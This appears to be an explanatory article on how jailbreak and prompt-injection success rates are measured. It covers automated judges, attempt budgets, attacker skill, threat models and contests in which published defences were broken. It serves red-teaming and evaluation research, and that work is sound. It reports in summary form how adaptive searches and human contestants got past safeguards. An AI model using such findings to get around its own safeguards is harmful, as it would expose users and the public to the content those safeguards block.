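# Jailbreak Success Rates and the Attackers Who Produce Them

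## What a jailbreak success rate counts

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards exist to prevent, such as giving instructions for building a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "safeguard" for any measure that protects against harm from an AI system. Companies usually combine several. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains its models to refuse forbidden requests, runs classifiers (separate programs that flag likely misuse) and looks for abuse after the fact. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set the classifiers for its Fable 5 model to block any request that does not look very clearly safe. Such a wide margin blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. An attacker using the company's own service has to get past whatever safeguards are switched on, so the success rate applies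 to the model as its maker had set it up at the time.

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its failures. Red teams traditionally reported examples of those failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that red teams increasingly report a number, the attack success rate, which people then use to claim that one system is safer than another. For example, OpenAI reports that on its own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, leaving 8.5% and 41% not refused. A person or program produced those jailbreaks, and a more skilled or more patient attacker might have got different figures from the same two models. It is therefore unclear how much of a success rate is due to the model and how much to the attacker.

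### Goals, budgets and judges

A goal is one forbidden request that an attacker tries to get answered. The attempt budget is how many tries, or how much time or money, the attacker may spend on that goal. The judge is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success.

The choice of judge can greatly change a jailbreak's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 50 harmful requests. They scored the responses with three automated judges. The crudest judge counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and by that standard one method succeeded in 96.0% of cases. The same method's success rate was 2.7% under a judge that also scored how specific and convincing the response was. When the researchers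 read 50 of this method's responses themselves, they found that 31 merely restated the request.

Even a fairly good judge bends the figure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for one try per goal. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, checked their automated judge against human labels. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures. At those error rates a true 50% comes out as about 39%. A comparison between models survives this if the judge errs equally on all of them. If it does not, two equally weak models can get different scores. In an example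 that Chouldechova and colleagues work through, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

Security researchers record choices like these in a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they want, what they can see and what resources they have. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a threat model with a rule for success, a distribution of goals, and conditions covering the attackers' resources and information. A published rate then estimates the chance of success over all the goals the testers had in mind, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among future patients. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the quantities they estimate are comparable.

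### Attempts, goals and attackers

Chouldechova and colleagues note that an "attack success rate" is a share of goals, not a share of attacks as the name suggests. One can also count attempts or attackers, and the resulting rates may differ greatly.

The security company Dreadnode ran a free site, Crucible, where people tried to defeat protected AI applications, often by getting a secret out of them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of the site's records, up to March 2025, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. The records give three correct success rates for the same people attacking the same systems: 1.97% of attempts succeeded, 48.79% of pairings of a user with a challenge they tried ended in a solution, and 58.9% of users solved at least one challenge.

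The per-attempt figure is so low partly because it gives the most weight to the users who try most. One user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total, while the median user made 18. About a quarter of all attempts were on the hardest challenge, and only 0.03% of those succeeded. Persistent users working on a hard task lower the per-attempt rate, even if some of them eventually succeed.

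Success rates in large automated tests can also be calculated per goal or per attempt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers two Anthropic models, 7,826 goals and hundreds of thousands of attempts. If no goal was achieved more than once, the success rate per goal would be at least 25 times the rate per attempt. Timm and colleagues count reusable methods instead. They report how many universal jailbreaks they found for each model, and call a jailbreak universal when it works on more than 75% of the goals in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

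### More than one try

Most per-goal rates give the attacker several tries and count the goal as reached if any of them works. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance of at least one success is 1% after one try, about 10% after ten and about 63% after a hundred. The increase comes only from the extra tries, since the attacker's skill and the model's resistance stay the same.

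Chouldechova and colleagues found this error in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues (2023) had reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an established rival, but they had drawn 392 responses per goal with their method and only one with the rival. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. Nguyen and colleagues showed the effect of repetition without a jailbreak method by giving Llama 2, an older model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one response per request, none of the three judges counted any response as a success. With 100 responses per request, the judge that tested for specific and convincing answers passed at least one response for half of the requests.

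The success rate also depends on the rule for combining tries. *The Great Pretender* (2026) compares the usual rule, which requires only one try to succeed, with a stricter rule that requires every try to succeed. If each try has a 90% chance of success and the attacker has five tries, the usual rule gives practically 100% and the stricter one gives 59%. The usual rule suits an attacker who needs an answer only once. But it counts a success on the first try the same as one that used the whole budget, so *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) offers a score that discounts a success by the number of extra steps it took.

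The formula assumes that p is the same on every try, which is not true of a person who learns from each refusal. The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries, as Nguyen and colleagues warn. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of failures and its errors were independent, it would mark 87% of goals as reached after 100 tries, even if every try had failed.

Goals also differ in difficulty, which an average success rate doesn't show. Each goal in one set might have a 1% chance of success per try, while in another set two goals in every hundred have a 50% chance and the rest have none. The average success rate after one try is 1% for both sets. After 100 tries, it is 63% for the first and 2% for the second. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore estimate how the chances are distributed across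 goals before predicting the success rate with more tries. In one of their tests, on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another after one try but a higher one by 15 tries.

### Who is attacking

With the budget and the judge fixed, the per-goal rate for a model m is an average over attackers and goals:

R(m) = Σ w(a) × v(g) × s(a, g, m), summed over every attacker a and every goal g

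Here s(a, g, m) is the chance that the judge counts attacker a as having reached goal g on model m within the budget. The weight w(a) is that attacker's share of the attacker population, which can include people or programs, and v(g) is the goal's share of the test. A tester who recruits different people changes w without changing the model.

In an invented example, 5% of novices and 60% of experts jailbreak model A, while 15% of novices and 40% of experts jailbreak model B.

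| | Novices only | Experts only | 90% novices, 10% experts | 20% novices, 80% experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | 49% |
| Model B | 15% | 40% | 17.5% | 35% |

When experts make up one third of the attackers, both models have a jailbreak success rate of 23.3%. A tester who recruits a smaller share of experts will report that B is the weaker model, and one who recruits a larger share will report that A is. Both results are correct for the attackers tested.

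If 70% of experts jailbroke B, with the other rates unchanged, experts would still outperform novices by 55 points on either model. But B would be 10 points weaker against both groups, so A would rank ahead whatever the mix of attackers. Changing the mix would change both models' overall rates but not their ranking. In the original table, changing the mix can reorder the models, because A's defences hold up better against novices and B's against experts. Statisticians call this an attacker-by-model interaction.

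Timm and colleagues report a real case that looks mostly like a shift. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model, then 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. On Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the red-teamer's were universal jailbreaks. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Grok was more vulnerable both times. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five fields, the success rates from the two sets of attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the red-teamer drew on the same techniques as the random search, so we would expect the orders to be similar. An attacker with quite different methods might have found different weak spots.

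### What "as much as the model" can mean

The claim that a success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model may refer to how much the rate changes when one of them is swapped. In the original table, replacing novices with experts changes model A's rate by 55 points and model B's by 25, while swapping the models changes the rate by 10 points for novices and 20 for experts. But the size of these changes depends on which attackers and models are compared. On Grok 4.5, switching from random combinations to the red-teamer's raised the share of universal jailbreaks by about 71 points. With the red-teamer's combinations, switching from Grok to Gemini lowered the share by 31 points, and switching from Grok to Claude Fable 5, on which neither set of combinations produced a universal jailbreak, lowered it by 77.

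The claim may instead be about shares of variance. This calculation uses a full table of attackers against models and divides the spread among its cells into shares due to differences between attackers, differences between models, and particular pairings. In the original invented table, the attackers account for about 86% of the spread, the models for a little over 1% and the pairings for 12%. Nguyen and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their results for eight methods and three models allow it. Under the judge that checked for specific and convincing answers, the models account for roughly 38%, the methods for 33%, and pairings and chance together for just under 30%. The claim's "as much as" is therefore nearly right for these eight automated methods, which had unequal budgets, and three small models. If the eight methods had been nearly alike, their share would have been close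 to zero.

The claim may instead be that models change rank depending on the attacker, which is what someone choosing between two models most needs to know. Attackers can account for most of the variance without any such reversal. In the altered example, where 70% of experts succeed against B, attackers account for 97% of the variance, but the order of the models never changes. Nguyen and colleagues' table does show a reversal between single methods. One method succeeded on 32% of goals against Vicuna and 50% against Qwen3, while another succeeded on all goals against Vicuna and 36% against Qwen3. The first gap is only nine goals out of 50, from a single run, and the researchers don't claim that their differences are statistically significant. Averaged over all eight methods, Vicuna was the weakest model under every judge.

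People who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about how to interpret a success rate. One view is that the rate describes the whole test, so nobody can attribute it to the model without naming the attackers, goals, budget and judge. Another is that only the strongest attacker matters, because a model that one capable person can break is unsafe however many novices fail. A third is that a test with a standard attacker does measure the model, because if every model faces the same attacks, the differences between their rates must come from the models.

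## The view that the rate belongs to the whole test

Chouldechova and colleagues, six researchers at Microsoft, make the fullest case that a jailbreak success rate describes a whole test and not just the model in it. Their position paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that people conclude too quickly from a higher success rate that one system is less safe or that one attack works better. They do not object to red teaming itself.

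### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a drug trial as a comparison. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures indisputably describe what happened to those patients. Whether the treatment would help other patients is an inference that depends on how researchers chose the patients as well as how many they enrolled. Concluding that the new treatment is better requires a further inference, because survival rates leave out side effects and cost.

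Chouldechova and colleagues think that jailbreak research often makes comparisons as flawed as comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one. Recruiting more patients would not help, because the two survival rates would be more precise but would still measure different things.

Formally, their probabilistic threat model is (S, D, C). S is the success criterion: S(R, P) equals 1 if response R to request P is truly harmful and 0 if it is not. D is the distribution of goals, and C stands for the conditions. Testers never have S or D themselves. They have a judge, which stands in for S, and a finite list of requests, which stands in for D. If the model gives one response per goal, the quantity they want is

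α = Pr[S(R, P) = 1], with P drawn from D

If the attacker gets K responses and needs only one success, it is

α(K) = Pr[S(R₁, P) = 1 or … or S(R_K, P) = 1], with P drawn from D

These are different quantities, even for the same model and the same attack.

Two published rates can then support a claim about safety if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the two underlying quantities would support the claim. The trial that mixes two-year and three-year survival fails this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each published rate accurately measures its own quantity. A trial that lost track of deaths in one group would fail this one. Precision alone satisfies neither condition. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could define a harmful response as any response containing the word "hibiscus", but this definition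 would be useless despite being exact.

### Comparisons of unlike quantities

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who drew 392 responses for their own method and one for a rival. For their own method, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of 49 output settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. The rival method revised its prompt over 500 steps, but they drew only one response, to the final version. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count the rival as successful if any of 392 versions, taken from its 500, had worked.

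Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some output settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how random the responses are. More randomness spread the chances of success over more requests, which hardly changes the rate after one try but raises it after many. The pattern was less clear on the smaller 7B version, where the single-response rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

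Chouldechova and colleagues then looked at a comparison by Chu and colleagues (2024) of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. That comparison counted a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 tries worked, but it gave the baseline, the plain request with no jailbreak, only one try. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries as well, on Llama 2 at a high temperature, it succeeded on 83% of the 160 requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored less than 60%.

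The 83% may be too high. It came from the judge that Huang and colleagues trained, not the one Chu and colleagues used. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 other plain requests 100 times each. The judge from Huang and colleagues counted 80% of these requests as answered, the judge that looked for specific and convincing answers counted 50%, and the researchers counted about 42% in an informal reading. So plain repetition probably succeeds less often than the 83% suggests, but still far more often than a single try. A new jailbreak method should have to beat it at the same number of tries.

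The budget can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues first found that one method beat another on Vicuna, 64% to 32%. When they allowed each method at most five responses per goal, the first method lost, 16% to 66%. The change also cut the first method's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

Current models raise a similar problem about what to divide by. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* now covers three Anthropic models, including Fable 5.1, which was added in a second round of testing. When an attacker program searched through many rewordings of each request, the study counted 8.5% of attempts as successful on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. But Fable 5 often returned no text. Among attempts that drew a reply, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%, respectively.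 The share of all attempts better measures how much protection the whole system gives. The share of answered attempts is meant to show how the model behaves once it engages, but the two models did not answer the same requests, and Fable 5 may have turned away the most blatant ones. Comparing one study's share of all attempts with another's share of answered attempts would be misleading.

### Errors by the judge

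Two rates may estimate matching quantities and still mislead, because the judge makes mistakes. Subtracting the true rate α from the expected measured rate, E = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), gives the average error:

E − α = FPR × (1 − α) − (1 − TPR) × α

Failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes inflate the measured rate when real successes are rare, and successes that it misses lower the rate when real successes are common. At its measured error rates, FAR.AI's judge would overstate any true rate below about 9% and understate any above it.

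If the judge has the same error rates on models A and B, the expected difference between them is

E(A) − E(B) = (TPR − FPR) × (α(A) − α(B))

If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the gap between models shrinks, by about a quarter with FAR.AI's error rates, but their order stays the same as long as the judge passes real successes more often than failures. The order can change if the error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two equally weak models score 46% and 60%. The figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly passes 16% of failures on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second. The judge is equally accurate on both models, but the scores still differ because its errors are mostly missed successes on the first and mostly accepted failures on the second.

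The example is invented, but Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real reversal. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran their jailbreak on two older Anthropic models. Its success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% when scored by a ChatGPT judge. The same researchers noticed that Claude 2.1 had a way of responding safely that they rarely saw in other models and that their judges often misclassified as harmful.

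Later work suggests that this is common. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks and responses fixed and changed only the judge. They used Garak, a popular program that tests models for weaknesses, whose built-in judges mostly match patterns in the text. Replacing these judges with a language model changed more than 5% of verdicts in 22 of 25 attack categories, and more than half of the verdicts in six categories.

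*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. People labeled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful and found only about 22% of them harmful. The researchers then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. One attack method tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives a judge many chances to flag a harmless response as harmful. This method had the highest success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for wrongly flagged responses.

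These were hard cases, because the researchers labelled only responses that one judge had already counted as successful jailbreaks. On two more conventional sets of human-labelled responses, Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found that the best of six judges was right 92.3% and 95.2% of the time. The team that developed that judge also built the first set. A judge's error rate in one study is weak evidence of its error rate in another. For example, a judge called HarmBench was right 88.3% of the time on one of Mu's sets and 82% of the time in a small check reported in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026). In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy on plain requests ranged from 45% to 58% depending on the model.

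Good judges can also inflate the low success rates typical of the best-defended models. Mu's best judge wrongly counted 5.8% of the failures in the first set as successes. At that rate, it would give a success rate of nearly 6% for a model that nobody had jailbroken.

Testers who know the judge's error rates can estimate α by solving the formula for it, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes. But Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that using the same error rates for two models can itself rank them in the wrong order.

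### Randomness in judging and in making the attack

Language models used as judges can give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, measured this effect in *The Great Pretender*. They ran four automated attacks on five open-weight models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and scored the results with two versions of Llama Guard, a judge made by Meta. They repeated each attack with five random seeds and varied the randomness of the model, the judge and the search for a working prompt.

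They illustrate the problem with ten responses, of which seven are clearly harmful and three are borderline, each equally likely to be judged harmful or harmless. A single round of judging can give a success rate anywhere from 70% to 100%. If a response counts only when the judge calls it harmful ten times in a row, the borderline ones almost never count and the rate is about 70%.

In the experiments, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, depending on the attack, model and judge. For one attack it fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's temperature at zero, the requirement made no difference, so inconsistent verdicts explain the whole decline. Raising the judge's temperature from zero to one lowered the rates by 15 to 54 points, and the largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was under the ten-verdict rule. (The paper's introduction describes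 this effect as inflation, but its results show a fall.)

The rule for accepting a prompt while building the attack also affected the rate. When the search kept only prompts that had passed ten times in a row, the final rate under the ten-verdict rule was 12 to 30 points higher than when one pass was enough. Two studies using an attack of the same name could therefore get rates 30 points apart because of a setting that neither reports. The model's own temperature changed the rate by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction.

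The attacks ranked in the same order throughout, so these results are strong evidence against comparing percentages from different studies, but much weaker evidence against ranking attacks within one study. The models tested also had fairly weak safety training. The precision of the figures is unclear because the paper refers to a set of 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With 10 prompts, a single changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points.

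### Requests that are not harmful

The list of goals can be flawed even if the judge is perfect. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Without a jailbreak, models answered between 31% and 52% of them, and between 80% and 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

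Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests about political activities, despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. They checked the ten requests in this category against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two. The other seven were borderline, often because the request asked whether the model could do something forbidden, without asking it to do so.

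Harmless requests inflate the rate and also hide differences between models. Suppose 30% of the requests are harmless and two models answer all of them. If attackers succeed on 10% of the harmful requests with one model and 20% with the other, the reported rates are 37% and 44%, so the second model appears only slightly worse even though attackers succeed twice as often with it on harmful requests.

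Lists of goals also go out of date, because companies rewrite their policies. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* suggests this may be why newer models still answer some plain requests from a standard set. Success rates are also hard to compare between topics, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. A higher success rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder.

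### Where the attacker fits

Chouldechova and colleagues give goals a distribution, D, but place the attacker among the conditions, along with information and budget. This suits their examples, where the attacker is a program that anyone can run again, better than it suits a team of recruited people. The conditions could describe such a team, but the definition doesn't require testers to say which larger group the team represents, as it does for goals through D.

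One could add a distribution of attackers, A, so that the threat model becomes (S, D, A, C). The recruited attackers are then a sample from A, usually a small one. Suppose ten people try 100 goals each and succeed half the time overall. Treating these as 1,000 independent results gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But if individual success rates in the wider population have a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of these ten people contributes a standard error of 6.3 points, and giving each of them more goals would not reduce it. When the same ten people attack two models, much of this uncertainty cancels out of the comparison, and the rest comes from people who do unusually well against one of the models.

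An explicit distribution also lets others reuse the result. If a company tests its model mostly with experts but records results for experts and novices separately, it can estimate the rate for a mostly novice population, which it could not do from a single pooled figure.

Finally, a tester who writes down A must also decide whether to average over attackers at all. If one attacker in a hundred can reach a goal, that goal adds 1% to an average over attackers, but it counts in full if the tester asks whether anyone can reach it. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss this choice at length for repeated tries and for sets of attack prompts, and it also arises with people.

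### Judges and goals as rival explanations

If a success rate belongs to the whole test, the attacker is only one of several reasons two rates might differ. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* allows a rough comparison of these reasons on recent models. Its five judges, each a leading model from a different company, reviewed the same 6,840 attempts that a first judge had flagged. The strictest confirmed 20.0% of them and the most lenient 66.5%. The study normally counts a success when at least four of the five agree, but also reports results under other rules. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The rows for attacks and goals use the four-judge rule, and the rows for goals and judging rules combine the two attacks.

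| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: one persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Attack: search through many rewordings | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Goals: cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Goals: crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Rule: at least one judge of five | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| Rule: at least four judges | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Rule: all five judges | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

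Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 on cybersecurity and stronger on crime and economic harm. It looks slightly weaker if one judge's vote is enough to count an attack as successful, and clearly stronger if four judges must agree. Switching from one attack to the other nearly closes the gap but does not reverse it. In this study, the order of the two models depends more on the goals and the judging rule than on the choice of attack.

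That doesn't show that attackers matter less in general, because both attacks were automated and used similar attacker models. The attacker model also changed before Fable 5.1 was tested, which may explain part of Fable 5.1's higher rates. That change cannot explain the reversal between judging rules, because every rule was applied to the same responses. Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every row, so that result does not depend on these choices.

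### Whether any two studies can be compared

Studies with different procedures can still be comparable by this standard, because Chouldechova and colleagues ask that they measure the same quantity, not that they use the same procedure. Their example is a test for toxic speech in Canada, which needs different materials in English and French but can apply one definition of toxic speech to both. Two jailbreak studies could likewise use different judges and different lists of requests, provided that each judge tracks the same criterion well and each list represents the same range of goals. Conversely, if a company trains its new model on the test questions, running the same test again no longer measures the same thing.

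A large enough difference in reported rates can also show which model is weaker even when the measurements are imperfect. Suppose two studies estimate the same quantity for different models, and we know only that each study's judge catches at least 70% of real successes and wrongly passes at most 5% of failures. Leaving sampling error aside, a reported 10% then means a true rate between 5% and 14%, and a reported 60% means one between 58% and 86%. The second model is weaker whatever the exact errors were. Reported rates of 46% and 60% would not show which model is weaker, because the true rate for the first could be anywhere from 43% to 66%.

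The objection is stronger against the published record than against the principle. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code. They ran new experiments for their own case studies because the existing records were not detailed enough. For many older results, nobody can now tell whether the underlying quantities match.

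Their argument also does not apply to much red teaming, because many red teams only want to find weaknesses. One confirmed jailbreak proves that a way past the safeguards exists, regardless of how the attacker chose the goal or how many tries it took.

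## The view that only the strongest attacker matters

The view that a model is unsafe if one capable attacker can break it comes from a long tradition in security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley describes the modern version before criticising it. An attacker has a list of possible attacks and keeps trying until one succeeds or the list runs out. The defender is safe if every attack is blocked, and only then, because the attacker will find any that is left open. Blocking 99 attacks out of 100 achieves nothing. On these assumptions, an average over weak attackers is uninformative, since it mostly reflects how often they failed to find the hundredth attack.

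Researchers who hold this view want defences tested by adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to the defence. But these attackers also have to be skilled. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. The designers had already tried to test these defences with adaptive attacks, but their tests were not thorough enough.

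### Twelve defences retested

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied this standard to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included special instructions to the model, extra training, filters and hidden checks. Two of the tests involved requests for harmful content, and the other ten involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email.

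The researchers attacked all 12 defences with programs, and most of them with people as well. The programs could revise their attacks after seeing how the system responded, and some also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. One defence had a reported attack success rate of 2% against a fixed set of attacks, and a search program raised that to 96%.

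The table gives results for this program on two models from 2025. The program could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 test cases. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the test, and the median number of queries covers only the cases where the program succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search | GPT-5 Mini: median queries |
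|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, while the search program succeeded in about half to four fifths of cases. Gemini was weaker in every row under the search, so the fixed attack never ranked the two models in the wrong order. But it badly understated how weak both were, and it made PIGuard and MELON look perfect on Gemini.

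Knowing the defence's design helped the attacker. The search program beat MELON on a third model, Llama 3.3, 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its paper and code.

### One person or five hundred

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The contestants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, so they had less information than security researchers traditionally assume an attacker has. They still beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, people collectively succeeded in all of them, while the program succeeded in 69%.

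"Collectively" means that a scenario counted as beaten if any participant beat it. If s(a, g, m) is again the chance that attacker a reaches goal g on model m, and attackers succeed independently, the expected collective rate is

Σ v(g) × [1 − Π (1 − s(a, g, m))], with the product over attackers and the sum over goals

The expected rate for the best single attacker is

max Σ v(g) × s(a, g, m), with the maximum over attackers and the sum over goals

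The collective rate is never lower than the best individual's rate, and in the contest it was much higher. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, or about 22 scenarios, compared with 69%, or 20 scenarios, for the program. The other two did worse than the program. The program had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have helped it considerably. The collective rate describes attackers who pool their methods, so the individual rate is more relevant to a lone attacker.

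A collective rate also rises with the size of the group, so a crowd can get a perfect score even if each member has very little chance alone. If each person independently has a 1% chance of beating a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten people, 87% for 200 and 99.3% for 500. With 29 independent scenarios, 500 such people would beat all of them about 83% of the time, while 200 would do so less than 2% of the time. In the contest, usually fewer than 500 people tried each scenario.

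The strength of the best attacker also depends on the pool from which testers recruit. Suppose that skill follows a bell curve. The best of 10 people chosen at random will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 500 about 3.0. A tester who recruited 100 people from a pool with a mean one standard deviation higher could expect the best of them to be about 3.5 above the original mean, which is higher than the best of 500 from the original pool.

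A worst-case result therefore also depends on the attackers, mainly when they fail. One success shows that the defense can be broken, however large the group was, but if nobody succeeds, a larger or more skilled group still might. Nasr and colleagues accept this, writing that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A model that withstands 50 contestants has passed an easier test than one that withstands 500 from the same pool.

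Averaging over the contestants would have been a poor way to judge the defences. Nasr and colleagues report the share of submissions that succeeded with and without the defence for 30 pairings of a defence and a model. In 17 pairings, the share was higher with the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Different people may have attacked the two versions, or contestants may have tried harder on one or reused on it what they had learned from the other. Nasr and colleagues also warn that most attacks in an open contest may come from inexperienced people and people who repeatedly submit the same thing.

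### When every model breaks

Recording only whether anyone has beaten a model cannot rank models that have all been beaten. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts at prompt injection on 13 models. Attackers beat every model at least once, but the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attacker succeeded in 35% of the scenarios against Opus and in all of them against Gemini. These figures describe older models, since Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

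The share of scenarios that at least one person beat still focuses on the strongest attackers, and it differs between models. The number of attackers probably does not explain the gap, because most models had between 130 and 160. However, Opus received fewer attempts than Gemini, 12,000 against 19,600, which may have made its share somewhat lower.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran a selection of successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. This supports testing with strong attacks, since those that beat the best-defended model also worked widely on the others. A test built only from attacks on Qwen3 VL would have made Opus look invulnerable.

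The main objection to the worst-case standard is that it ignores how much effort an attack takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, point out that if attackers get ten tries, a model broken on the first try and one broken only on the tenth have the same attack success rate. They want to measure the computation an attacker needs to break a system, which security engineers call the work factor. They blame the original overconfidence in the 12 broken defences on incomplete accounting of this effort. In their view, a defence only needs to make attacks require more computation than realistic attackers can manage.

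Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with three automated attacks, allowing ten steps per goal, and recorded how much computation each attack needed to succeed on half of the goals. One comparison was between Qwen3 4B and a version with extra safety training. The extra training lowered the highest success rate of any attack from 98% to 83%, but it raised the minimum computation needed to succeed on half of the goals by only about 16%.

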